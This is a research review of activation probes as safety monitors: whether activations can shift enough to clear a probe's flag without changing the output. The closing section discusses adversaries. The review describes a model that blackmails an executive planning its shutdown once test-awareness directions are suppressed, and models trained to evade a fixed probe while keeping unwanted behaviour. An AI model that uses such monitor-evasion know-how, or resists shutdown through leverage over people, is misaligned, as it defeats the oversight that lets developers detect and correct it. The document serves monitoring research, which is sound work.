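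Whether an activation can move far enough to remove a probe's flag before the output changes much also depends on the probe's threshold. Suppose a harmful prompt's activation scores 4 on a linear probe and a harmless prompt's scores 0. As the activation moves in a straight line from the harmful prompt's to the harmless one's, the score falls evenly, but the output stays close to the harmful prompt's until about halfway and then changes sharply. With a threshold of 3, the flag disappears a quarter of the way along, when the output has barely changed, whereas with a threshold of 1 it disappears three quarters of the way along, after the sharp change.

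In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this with probes. They studied diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. Small nonlinear probes could estimate from a single activation how much of the text was already filled in. The researchers then shifted the activations at layer 6 of one of these models, LLaDA, toward those typical of another stage of this process.

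The probes' estimates shifted too, but later layers corrected most of the error, and the estimates were nearly back to normal by the last layers. Only shifts toward extreme stages left a lasting difference. Shifts in early layers affected the output about as much as random changes of the same length, while shifts at layer 29 had roughly twice the effect of random ones. So even a change along a meaningful direction could make an early probe give a wrong reading that the model later largely corrects. In this case the model can recompute the right value because it can still count the remaining blanks, but it may not be able to do so for every property that a probe detects.

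### Damped changes can still affect the text

The plateau experiments measured the response at the position where the change was made. Other positions may pick up the change before it fades. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added a concept vector to the activations of one of ten sentences in a prompt for Llama 3.1 8B. The change shrank exponentially along its original direction over the following layers. Yet when the researchers added the vector at layer 2 and asked the model which sentence they had altered, it answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

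The trace had spread through attention. In a version with five sentences, all 32 attention heads in the next layer increased their attention most to the altered sentence. So a change that has nearly vanished at its own position can still determine a later answer.

Much smaller changes can also disrupt some tasks than a plateau suggests. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026), the largest push that kept Qwen2.5-7B's multiplication accuracy within 5 percentage points of normal was 1% of the residual stream's length. The 40-degree rotation in GPT-2 was 68 times as large relative to the vector's length. The two results are hard to compare directly because the GPT-2 result concerns a single prediction, while the multiplication result concerns a complete answer in which every digit has to be right.

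Not every architecture damps changes. Looped language models pass their activations through the same layers several times. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) found that added noise shrank from one pass to the next in some designs and grew in others.

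## A birth-year probe in Llama 2 that reads directions the model does not use

Directions with little effect on the output matter for monitoring only if probes put weight on them. Emneby and colleagues tested this with probes that estimate a person's year of birth from Llama 2's activations. One standard fitting method produced a probe that looked accurate, but swapping values along its direction did not change the model's answer about the birth year. Adding a penalty on large weights produced a probe whose direction did affect the answer.

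### How much weight each direction gets

A regression probe predicts a number f from an activation. Ordinary least squares, which is unregularized, finds the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors over n examples. Ridge regression adds a regularization term to that sum, λ times the squared length of the weight vector, so a larger λ leads to smaller weights.

To compare the two, Emneby and colleagues describe each activation by its coordinates along the principal directions. These are perpendicular directions along which the coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. They also shift the activations and the target so that both average zero. Let z_j be the coordinate of example j along one principal direction, and f_j its target. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the best weight on one direction doesn't depend on the weights on the others, and the problem splits into a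 small problem for each direction. The weight w on a direction is the one that minimizes

Σ_j (w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w (Σ_j z_j² + λ) = Σ_j z_j f_j. Dividing both sides by n turns the sums into a variance and a covariance:

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

The covariance is between the coordinate and the target, and the variance is the coordinate's. This formula does not depend on what the model does with the direction.

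With λ = 0, the weight is the covariance divided by the variance, which causes trouble in quiet directions, where activations hardly vary. Suppose a direction has nothing to do with birth years. In a finite sample, its covariance with the target will still not be exactly zero. Its typical size is σ_v σ_f / √n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the target. Dividing by the variance σ_v² leaves a weight of about

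σ_f / (σ_v √n)

Without a ridge penalty, a direction's weight doubles if the direction varies half as much. In ridge regression, the denominator of the weight can't fall below λ/n, so the weight shrinks toward zero as the variation does.

The table shows this calculation for three invented directions, with 8,000 examples and a target whose standard deviation is 1. The last column uses λ/n = 1.25, which corresponds to the penalty that worked best in Llama 2.

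| Direction | Standard deviation | Covariance with target | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ/n = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the target | 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated, varies as much | 2 | 0.022 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Unrelated, quiet | 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

Without the penalty, the quiet direction gets, by chance, more than five times the weight of the direction that carries the signal. The penalty reduces that weight to almost zero. An activation has thousands of dimensions, so a probe may have many such directions to put weight on.

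As λ grows, the weights in ridge regression become proportional to each direction's covariance with the target, so a direction unrelated to the target gets little weight even if the activations vary a lot along it. In Llama 2, the variance along the largest principal direction was 25,570, but the best regularized probe gave that direction little weight. The variance along the probe's own direction was 3.83.

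### Swapping birth years

Emneby and colleagues used 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" for people born between 1900 and 1999, so the next token gives the decade. They averaged the ten possible digits, weighted by the model's probabilities, to get an expected decade. The probes read the activation at the last token of the name, at layer 8 of Llama 2 7B, where interventions worked best.

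To test whether the model uses a probe's direction, the experiment replaces the first person's activation along that direction with the second person's. If the model uses the direction, and the first person was born in the 1920s and the second in the 1980s, the swap should move the model's expected decade toward 8. The error is the squared difference between the expected decade after the swap and the second person's true decade. For comparison, DAS finds a direction by training directly on the results of such swaps.

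| Direction | Error of the probe's estimates | Error after swap | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularized probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Regularized probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The first column of numbers gives the squared error as a share of the variance in birth years, on the examples used for fitting. (DAS doesn't fit a probe, so its figure is for a linear readout along its direction.) The unregularized probe is by far the best on this measure, but its squared error after a swap is 13.7, the same as with no swap. The other two directions roughly halve that squared error, which reduces its square root from about 3.7 decades to 2.7 and 2.5, so even the best direction controls the answer only partly.

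The researchers fitted the regularized probes only to predict birth years and used swaps only to choose among about a dozen values of λ. One of these probes was still within 26.3 degrees of the direction DAS found, far closer than expected by chance.

A swap replaces exactly the component that the probe reads, so the probe's estimate for the first person becomes the one it would give for the second. With the unregularized probe, the estimate can jump from the 1920s to the 1980s while the model's expected decade stays the same. The researchers measured only the model's answer at one position and did not check the text that would follow.

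Testing the unregularized probe on new people would have revealed a problem. When Emneby and colleagues fitted on 80% of the examples, its error was 0.05 on those examples and 0.38 on the rest, while the regularized probe's errors were 0.27 and 0.28. This is ordinary overfitting. With 8,000 examples and 4,096 weights, least squares could explain about half the variance of a target made of random numbers. Still, an error of 0.38 means the probe explained 62% of the variance among people not used to fit it, so a developer who fitted no other probe might well have accepted it.

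The unregularized probe spread its weight thinly over many principal directions. Each direction that was examined had little effect on the answer, but a combination might have had more. The researchers therefore ran DAS within the span of the 100 directions with the largest weights, which held 34.8% of the probe's squared weight, and found no combination that affected the answer. They also used half the prompts to find the principal directions and the other half to measure covariances. For 3,976 of the 4,096 directions, the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero, about what chance alone would produce.

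Swaps along the two probes' directions differ in size. Activations have a standard deviation of 0.14 along the unregularized probe's direction, so a typical swap moves the activation by about 0.2, compared with about 2.8 along the regularized probe's direction. The plateau experiments suggest that a small enough move has little effect in almost any direction. So the result doesn't show that the unregularized probe's direction is causally disconnected, and a larger push might reveal that it is dormant, though a typical swap is already enough to mislead the unregularized probe.

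### A toy model in which new data give no warning

Emneby and colleagues repeated the test on a small transformer whose correct outputs they could calculate exactly. It has four layers and activations of 64 numbers, and it predicts sequences made up of three symbols, generated by a random process with three hidden states. To predict well, it must track the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. The probes estimate these three probabilities from the activations at the model's final normalization. The model computes only three logits from these activations, so nearly all of the 64 dimensions there do not affect the output.

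The researchers used every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise. The unregularized probe's error was 0.00009, compared with 0.004 for the regularized one. They then moved activations by the amounts each probe associated with a given change in the probabilities. The model's output changed nearly as it should with the regularized probe (an error of 0.002) but barely changed with the unregularized one (an error of 0.214).

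Testing on new data would have led to choosing the wrong probe in this model. On sequences left out of the fitting, the unregularized probe's error was 0.0004 and the regularized probe's was 0.005, more than ten times as large. Quiet directions in this network evidently carry a faint but reliable trace of the hidden state, which the formula then amplifies. Emneby and colleagues leave open where this trace comes from. The result matters for monitoring because probes are usually tested by their accuracy on new examples, and here the more accurate probe used a direction that had no effect on the output.

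### Why large weights make a score sensitive

The smallest change to an activation that shifts a linear probe's score by Δ has length Δ / |w|, where w is the probe's weight vector, so a longer w makes the score more sensitive. Large weights on quiet directions, along which normal activations hardly vary, make w longer but add little to the spread of scores on normal inputs. The scores therefore look normal until an activation moves along those directions.

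The errors and variances in the table imply that the unregularized probe's weight vector has a length of about 6.7 and the regularized probe's about 0.34. Moving an activation by 0.15 along the unregularized weight vector therefore shifts that probe's estimate by one standard deviation of the birth years. The same shift in the regularized probe's estimate takes a move of 2.9 along its own weight vector, almost twenty times as far. For comparison, the activations have a standard deviation of about 160 along the largest principal direction.

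Much of the probe's sensitivity is to directions that the model doesn't seem to respond to. The 100 directions that DAS searched without success account for about a third of the probe's squared weight, so a move confined to them would need a length of about 0.25 to have the same effect on the estimate. Ordinary swaps along these directions didn't affect the model's answer, but a move of this size might be larger than those that occur naturally.

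The activations can be pictured as points on a nearly flat sheet of paper, with harmful texts on the left and harmless ones on the right. A linear probe's boundary is a plane that cuts the sheet along a line between the two groups. If the plane stands upright, a point near the left edge has to move some distance across the sheet to reach it. If the plane tilts around that line until it lies almost flat against the paper, every point stays on the same side, but each can now cross the boundary by moving a short distance up or down, off the paper.

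Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, calculated the effect of such a tilt for an example where the variance is 1 along the sheet and one millionth perpendicular to it. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the points, but cuts the distance from a typical point to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

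For two classes of equal size, Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, give the average distance to the boundary as

½ |difference between the class averages| · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the probe's weight vector and the line joining the two averages. The distance is greatest when the weight vector lies along that line. In their tests on images of handwritten digits, weaker regularization let the boundary fit the training data better by tilting toward directions of low variance. These were classifiers of images, but the geometry is the same for a linear probe on activations.

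### Classifiers that sort texts into two groups

Emneby and colleagues studied only one language model, Llama 2 7B, and their probe predicted birth year, a continuous quantity. Most probes in practice are instead classifiers fitted by logistic regression, which the study did not test. Developers often already regularize these classifiers. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, fits logistic probes with a penalty on squared weights, using settings from earlier work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organization.

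That work first rescales the activations so that every coordinate has a variance of 1, which is common but can undo part of the protection. To use the resulting weights on the original activations, one has to divide each by its coordinate's standard deviation. As Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe*, this raises the weights on coordinates that barely vary. For ridge regression with uncorrelated coordinates, the weight on the original scale would be

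w = (covariance / variance) · 1 / (1 + λ/n)

so the penalty would shrink every weight by the same factor and leave the quiet coordinates as overweighted as before. Real coordinates are correlated, and the penalty still holds back combinations of them that stay quiet after rescaling.

The closest thing to a classification version of the birth-year test comes from Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They calculated probes for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Along each principal direction of the variation within the classes, their probe's weight is proportional to

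difference between the class averages / (variance within the classes + λ)

This has the same form as the regression formula, with the difference between the averages in place of the covariance. When λ is very large, the probe points straight from one average to the other. A smaller λ gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary little.

The probes that classified best used a fairly small λ, about equal to the average variance per dimension. They scored a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the plain difference between averages. But they were not the best directions for changing the model's behavior. To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker added each one to the activations at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same small amount. For truthfulness, a direction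 with this λ shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference between averages did. For sentiment, the figure was 76 to 100%, but it fell to 22 to 54% when the probe and the intervention used the same texts.

So, unlike the unregularized birth-year probe, these probes are not inert, though they are clearly tilted. The cosine between their weight vectors and the difference between averages was 0.25 to 0.46, so by Tanay and Griffin's formula, an average example is only 25 to 46% as far from the boundary as it would be with an untilted probe. Sadeghi and Becker caution that a trained logistic probe may behave differently from their calculated ones when it has more dimensions than examples. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), an earlier study, found that trained logistic probes and the difference between averages classified about equally well, but that the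 difference between averages had more influence on the model's outputs.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined an existing truth probe in Gemma-2-9B on prompts that told the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder once by how closely they aligned with the probe's weight vector and once by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

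Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6% of the answers but shifted the probe's reading by 24%, compared with a 5% shift for the shared features. About 94% of the answers therefore stayed the same, though their logits may have changed.

A logistic probe gave a similar result in a much smaller model. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained probes to tell whether Pythia 70M had memorized a text, and tested them on texts that the probes had not seen. They measured how much more accurately a probe did this than it distinguished two kinds of text that the model hadn't memorized. Deleting the probe's direction at one layer lowered this difference in accuracy at that layer from 0.643 to 0.161. The model still recited the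 memorized texts, and the typical probability it gave each token fell by at most about 11%.

### Deleting a direction leaves the information in place

Deleting a probe's direction from every activation makes the probe give the same score for every input, but Jiang shows that the activations usually still contain what the probe detected. Fitting a new probe on the altered activations tests whether they do.

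Jiang worked mostly with four-layer networks of several architectures, with activations of 128 numbers. While reading a sequence, the networks had to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, how many brackets were open, or how a series of moves had rearranged three objects. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang fitted a new probe at the same layer. In a transformer that counts brackets, probe accuracy was 100% before and after the deletion. In a Mamba network (an alternative to transformers) that tracks odd and even, it went from 98.7% to 98.8%. Accuracy also stayed about the same after Jiang deleted every direction that the original probe depended on.

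Suppose a network writes the same yes-or-no value y twice, so that the activation is (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate just as well. Whether the network's own answer gets worse depends on which copy the later layers read. Jiang observed both outcomes. Deleting the probe's direction reduced the bracket-counting transformer's accuracy by close to a third, while the loss in the other two tasks was at most 5%.

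*Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025) did the same with probes for 55 kinds of harmful content in Llama 3.1 8B. New probes were again highly accurate after the deletion. But each kind of content had only ten prompts, and with so little data in thousands of dimensions, a probe can easily find a direction that separates the examples.

Escaping one fixed probe is therefore much easier than removing the information it detects. A short move along one direction can be enough to remove a flag, but the information is gone only when no new probe can read it. To measure how much this takes, Jiang deleted the probe's direction, fitted a new probe, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe beat chance. Many runs reached the limit of 100 deleted directions, out of 128, while a probe could still beat chance. The networks also depended on what these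 deletions removed. Excluding bracket counting, the deletions reduced the network's accuracy above chance by 78 to 98% in nine of ten combinations of architecture and task. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 4%.

The tenth combination was the Mamba network on the odd-or-even task, where the average loss was 46% and varied widely among four training runs. In one run, after 23 directions were deleted, new linear probes could no longer read the information at that layer better than chance, but the network still solved the task perfectly well. This happened in one of the 60 runs across all tasks and architectures.

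In larger models, the information seems to be more spread out. Jiang adapted two pretrained models, with 130 and 160 million parameters, to the odd-or-even and bracket-counting tasks. After Jiang deleted up to 256 of their 768 dimensions, new probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. Jiang did not test complete removal in any larger model, and a nonlinear probe might still find information that linear probes no longer can.

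A new probe's low accuracy can also be misleading. Rupa and Andy trained a model so that memorized and ordinary texts would look alike along the direction that a probe reads. New probes then got nearly every answer wrong. Reversing those answers would make nearly all of them right, so the low accuracy does not show that the training removed the information that separates the two kinds of text.

These results are only partly reassuring, because Jiang deleted the same directions from every activation and then fitted a new probe on labeled examples of the edited activations. A monitor in use stays fixed until someone refits it, which requires examples of activations that have changed in the relevant way. An adversary could also alter only the harmful activations, and in more than one direction. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that models trained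 against a fixed probe came to evade it while keeping the unwanted behavior.

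## The same text with different internal states: unspoken concepts and rounding errors

In most of the experiments so far, researchers edited a model's activations and checked whether the output changed, but activations also vary without edits. A model can copy the same sentence with different internal states, depending on what it was told to think about. Rounding errors shift its activations slightly when the server groups requests differently. In both cases, researchers have measured how a readout of the activations changes while the text stays the same.

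### The Jacobian lens

The evidence on unspoken concepts comes from the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, next or later in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the lens.

When the activation at layer ℓ and position t changes slightly, the last layer's vector at the same or a later position t′ shifts in proportion, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes this relation. Each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final vector per unit change in one coordinate of the activation. The lens uses the average of this matrix,

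J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over positions t, positions t′ from t onward, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own last steps, the normalization and the unembedding W_U:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The result is a ranked list of vocabulary tokens.

Averaging over prompts separates an activation's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one particular prompt. Suppose that in three prompts, a move of length 1 along some direction raises the logit of "orange" by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The same move changes the logit of "seven" by 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1, because the model uses the concept differently in each prompt. The averages are 0.4 for "orange" and 0 for "seven", so the lens associates the direction with "orange" only. Yet the direction affects "seven" in all three prompts,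 and its effect in the first is larger than any of its effects on "orange".

Each token has a J-lens vector, a direction in activation space given by the token's row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. The dot product of this vector with an activation works like a linear probe's score, but the probe needs no labeled examples because its weights come from the average effect of activations on the model's output. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) similarly tests whether the probability the lens gives to groups of tokens about evaluation or deployment can predict a model's behavior.

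### Concepts that do not appear in the copied text

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had instructions to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange" across a range of layers. The lens switched to "edly", the next token, only in the final layers. When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens at the same token showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", and then "seven" at successively later layers. In a third task, the model had to silently count the characters in each line of a passage. After a line of 40 characters, the lens showed "forty" and nearby numbers such as 39 and 41.

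Without such prompts, the target concept almost never appeared. But for the concepts and the sums, mentioning the target in the prompt had nearly the same effect as an instruction to focus on it, so part of the result is ordinary priming rather than a response to the instruction.

The clearest comparison used 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model had to copy a fixed sentence while either thinking about the concept or not thinking about it, and it copied the sentence exactly in every trial. Under both instructions, the concept reached the lens's top five at some copied token in nearly every trial. When the instruction was not to think about the concept, words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, but these words never appeared under the opposite instruction. A readout of the activations could therefore usually distinguish the two conditions,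 even though the copied text was identical. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model was registering its failure to suppress the concept, but they acknowledge that the words might reflect the instruction alone.

The outputs in these trials were identical, but the prompts differed. A classifier run on the whole conversation would have had the instruction in its input, but not the number seven, which was in neither the prompt nor the copied sentence.

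The logits may also have differed between the trials. When a model copies a sentence, one token usually has a much higher logit than the others, so the model can probably represent more unspoken content without changing the text than it could in a task where several tokens have similar logits.

### What lies outside the J-space

A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream, so there are many ways to write an activation as a sum of J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues look for a short sum, typically of at most 25 vectors with no negative coefficients. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, and the rest of the activation lies outside the J-space. The J-space component accounted for at most 10% of the activations' variance.

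The other 90% can still affect the output. The J-lens vectors typically span the entire residual stream, so no direction is perpendicular to all of them. The part of an activation outside the J-space is just the remainder after subtracting the closest short sum of J-lens vectors. For example, suppose there are two dimensions and two J-lens vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a sum may use only one of them. The nearest J-space point to the activation (3, 1) is then (3, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 1). This remainder is a J-lens vector, so adding more of it would favor the corresponding word.

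The remainder also affects what models write. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right column. The lens showed almost no number words, and changing the count there did not move the line breaks. The line-length information that determined the breaks must therefore have been outside the J-space, or at least outside what the lens can detect.

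For some other tasks, the J-space matters far more than its share of the variance suggests. The researchers asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They also asked it questions that depend on an unstated fact, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. For both tasks, they computed a direction for each concept by subtracting an overall average activation from the concept's average. They then split each direction into two parts and used each part to replace one concept with another.

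| Part used for the swap | New item among top five words | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part made up only 6 to 7% of the directions' variance in the naming task and roughly 10 to 15% in the question task. A probe using such a direction as its weight vector would therefore have most of its weight in the remainder, which hardly affects these answers on its own.

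The two parts can also change separately. In one test, the prompt told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. Instructions like this typically raised the lens reading for the imagined property by several standard deviations. Readings from probes for the same properties, with their J-space part removed, changed by no more than about one standard deviation. When the text really had the property, as with Python code, those probe readings changed by three to six standard deviations. The remainder evidently held information about the actual text that the instruction barely changed.

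### What happens when the J-space is suppressed

To suppress the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They spared the directions of tokens the model was already likely to write next, to disrupt its reasoning without simply blocking its answer. In the widest band, this reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step to nearly zero. Translations, summaries and sonnets from Sonnet 4.5 became worse than those from the smaller Haiku 4.5. But the model could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage almost as well as before. It also did much better on math problems when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly.

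Switching off a few attention heads had a milder effect. The researchers chose the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that most selectively pass J-space content between positions. In the most affected layers, a third of the lens's top 25 words dropped out of the list, but the model's top next token changed at only 5% of positions. With random heads, the figures were 14% and 2%. The readout can thus change substantially while the next token usually stays the same, though a change at one position in twenty would soon make longer texts diverge.

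### Irrelevant in one context or in every context

A direction can have no effect on the output in one context and a large effect in another. Let f_c(x) be the output when the activation is x and everything else, including the questions that follow, makes up the context c. A change v is irrelevant in this context if

f_c(x + v) = f_c(x)

and irrelevant in every context if the equation holds for all c. A change in the null space of an MLP's second matrix meets the stricter condition, while a change to a J-lens coordinate may meet only the weaker one.

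Gurnee and colleagues gave a model passages in languages such as Spanish that never named the language. They replaced the "Spanish" component of the model's activations with a "French" one and tested it on different tasks. The model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted it. But it answered "French" when asked to name the language, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. The results were similar across eight passages. Before the replacement, the name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so the lens could not be used to tell which tasks depended on it.

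A similar exchange for line lengths replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties. The line breaks stayed where they were, but the model's answer about the length of a line changed from 46 to 65.

One conversation can contain both kinds of context. In another experiment, the researchers added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the activations on the user's message. They told the model in the prompt that someone might have implanted a thought, and asked it to report the thought. The model did not write "lightning" until the point in its reply where it named the thought. Checking only the earlier part of the reply would have suggested that the change was harmless.

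Unlike a dormant direction, a J-lens coordinate can determine the answer even at an ordinary value, once the conversation makes it relevant. So what the user asks next partly determines which changes in a middle layer leave the text the same.

### How reliable the lens is

The lens has one direction per token, so it can miss concepts that take several tokens to write. "Blackmail", for instance, appeared only as the fragment "black". Some readouts made no sense to the researchers, who did not systematically measure how often this happens. A word's absence from the lens is therefore weak evidence that the activation does not contain the concept, and its presence is a reason to investigate further rather than proof that the concept is there.

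Errors in a J-lens vector are more serious when researchers use it to edit activations than when they only read them. Removing an imprecise direction leaves part of the concept in place and may also remove something unrelated. For example, at normal strength, exchanging small numbers produced the expected answer in none of 48 attempts, whereas exchanging countries did so in 42 of 48. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens vectors for numbers may not match the directions the model uses.

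In a blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Removing J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. An unspoken recognition of the test may have been restraining the model. Some of the effect may also have come through the text, because suppressing the direction for a word makes the model less likely to write that word, and what it writes affects what it does next. The removal cut the share of runs in which the model's written reasoning called the scenario a test from 71% to 3%. These written remarks are probably not the whole explanation, because the unmodified model also did not attempt blackmail in the 29% of runs in which it wrote no such remark.

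### Rounding errors behind identical tokens

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order when the batch size (the number of requests it handles at once) changes, so the same prompt can produce slightly different activations from one run to the next.

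In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how this affects probes in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B, using batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 in float32 and in the less precise 16-bit formats float16 and bfloat16. In bfloat16, changing the batch size typically moved the activation at the last prompt token by 0.5 to 1.3% of its length. The shift was about eight times smaller in float16, which stores three more binary digits of precision, as expected from rounding errors.

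A shift of 1% rotates a vector by at most 0.6 degrees, far less than the 40-degree activation plateau in GPT-2. Misspelling a word has a much larger effect at first. *Latent Undertow*, a paper from the company Zenity (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), found that a misspelling rotated the activation at the misspelled token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but less than 15% of that rotation remained about ten tokens later.

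Khatri trained probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews and to detect spam, then compared each probe's classifications of the same example in two runs. The table shows results for probes applied to the last layer at the twentieth generated token. The first numeric column shows the share of examples for which the two runs produced different tokens.

| Difference between the runs | Text diverged | Verdict flipped, same tokens | Verdict flipped, different tokens |
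|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, float32 | 0% | 0% | – |
| Batch size, float16 | 3.7% | 0.04% | 15.8% |
| float32 and float16 | 5.2% | 0.03% | 13.3% |
| Batch size, bfloat16 | 25.8% | 0.28% | 13.2% |
| float32 and bfloat16 | 32.6% | 0.24% | 12.9% |
| bfloat16 and float16 | 30.9% | 0.26% | 12.5% |

Changing the batch size in float32 flipped no verdicts. Other changes flipped 0.03 to 0.28% of verdicts when the tokens matched and 12.5 to 15.8% when they differed, so most of the instability came from the probe reading different text. The rate for matching tokens may be too high, because Khatri compared only the first, fifth, tenth and twentieth generated tokens, and some texts may have differed in between.

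Most of these changes don't show up in overall accuracy, because flips toward the right answer cancel flips toward the wrong one. At the twentieth token, 2.76% of all verdicts changed, but accuracy typically changed by only 0.31 percentage points.

Rounding errors also changed the model's choice of token more often than they changed a probe's verdict. At the last prompt token, using a different batch size in bfloat16 flipped 0.14% of verdicts but changed 2.1% of the model's next tokens. The two most likely tokens are often nearly tied, while most examples score far from a probe's threshold. Random rounding errors are therefore more likely to change the text without changing the verdict than the reverse.

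### Why noise does not measure a directed change

An adversary would not choose a direction at random. In d dimensions, a random change of length r typically shifts a linear probe's score by about

|w| · r / √d

while a change of the same length along the weight vector w shifts it by |w| · r. With 4,096 dimensions, the directed change is 64 times as effective. Suppose an activation has length 100, the weight vector has length 1, and the score is 0.5 above the threshold. Random noise of length 1 typically moves the score by about 0.016 and would practically never remove the flag. A move of length 1 against the weight vector lowers the score by 1, which is twice as much as necessary.

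Real rounding noise isn't uniformly random, so the factor of 64 is only a rough guide. Khatri found that the noise is largest in the directions along which activations vary most, so it does not avoid the directions that probes read. The noise also doesn't consistently push activations one way as batch size grows. If it did, the difference between batch sizes 4 and 16 would be about the sum of the differences between 4 and 8 and between 8 and 16. In the 16-bit formats, all three differences were about equal, as they would be if every batch size produced its own random error.

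A directed change would also have to keep the text the same, so its effect on the score depends on how much of the probe's weight lies in directions that do not affect the output. We cannot infer this share from the flip rates, because two probes could be equally stable under rounding errors even if one had nearly all its weight in such directions and the other had none.

The rates could also be higher for a safety monitor. Sentiment and spam are fairly easy to classify. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive because they must keep false alarms rare on harder examples, where scores are closer to the threshold.

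## What the cases share, where they differ, and what an adversary could do

The six cases differ in where they look for directions that do not affect the output and in what counts as no effect. Only the birth-year study moved activations along a probe's direction and then checked the model's answer.

### The six cases side by side

The last two rows both belong to the case of identical text with different internal states.

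| Source | Activation | Exact or approximate | Dimensions | Output compared | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | Final vector, GPT-2 Small | Approximate | About 12 of 768 | Loss and probabilities at one position | None |
| Cancedda | Residual stream, Llama 2 13B | Approximate, and only for the direct effect on the logits | 256 of 5,120 | Average loss on existing texts, a few generated samples | None |
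| Makelov and colleagues | Hidden layer of an MLP, GPT-2 Small | Exact | At least 2,304 of 3,072 | Logits (identical text follows from the algebra) | None |
| Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim | Early residual stream, six models | Approximate, small changes only | No fixed set | Late-layer vector, next-token probabilities | None |
| Emneby and colleagues | Residual stream at layer 8, Llama 2 7B | Approximate | The probe's direction, plus a search among 100 others | Expected decade at one position | Regression on birth year |
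| Gurnee and colleagues | Residual stream, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No edit in the copying test | Not measured | Text of a copied sentence | Jacobian lens |
| Khatri | Activations of three models under rounding errors | No edit | Not measured | Tokens at up to four positions | Sentiment and spam classifiers |

The hidden layer of the MLP has the largest space of directions with no effect on the output. This space has three quarters of the layer's dimensions, and a change of any size within it leaves the output the same. But many probes, including those of Emneby and colleagues and of David and colleagues, read the residual stream. There, the only direction with exactly no effect is the mean direction, in models that use LayerNorm. Other directions can have almost no effect, depending on the prompt, the size of the change and how precisely the output is measured.

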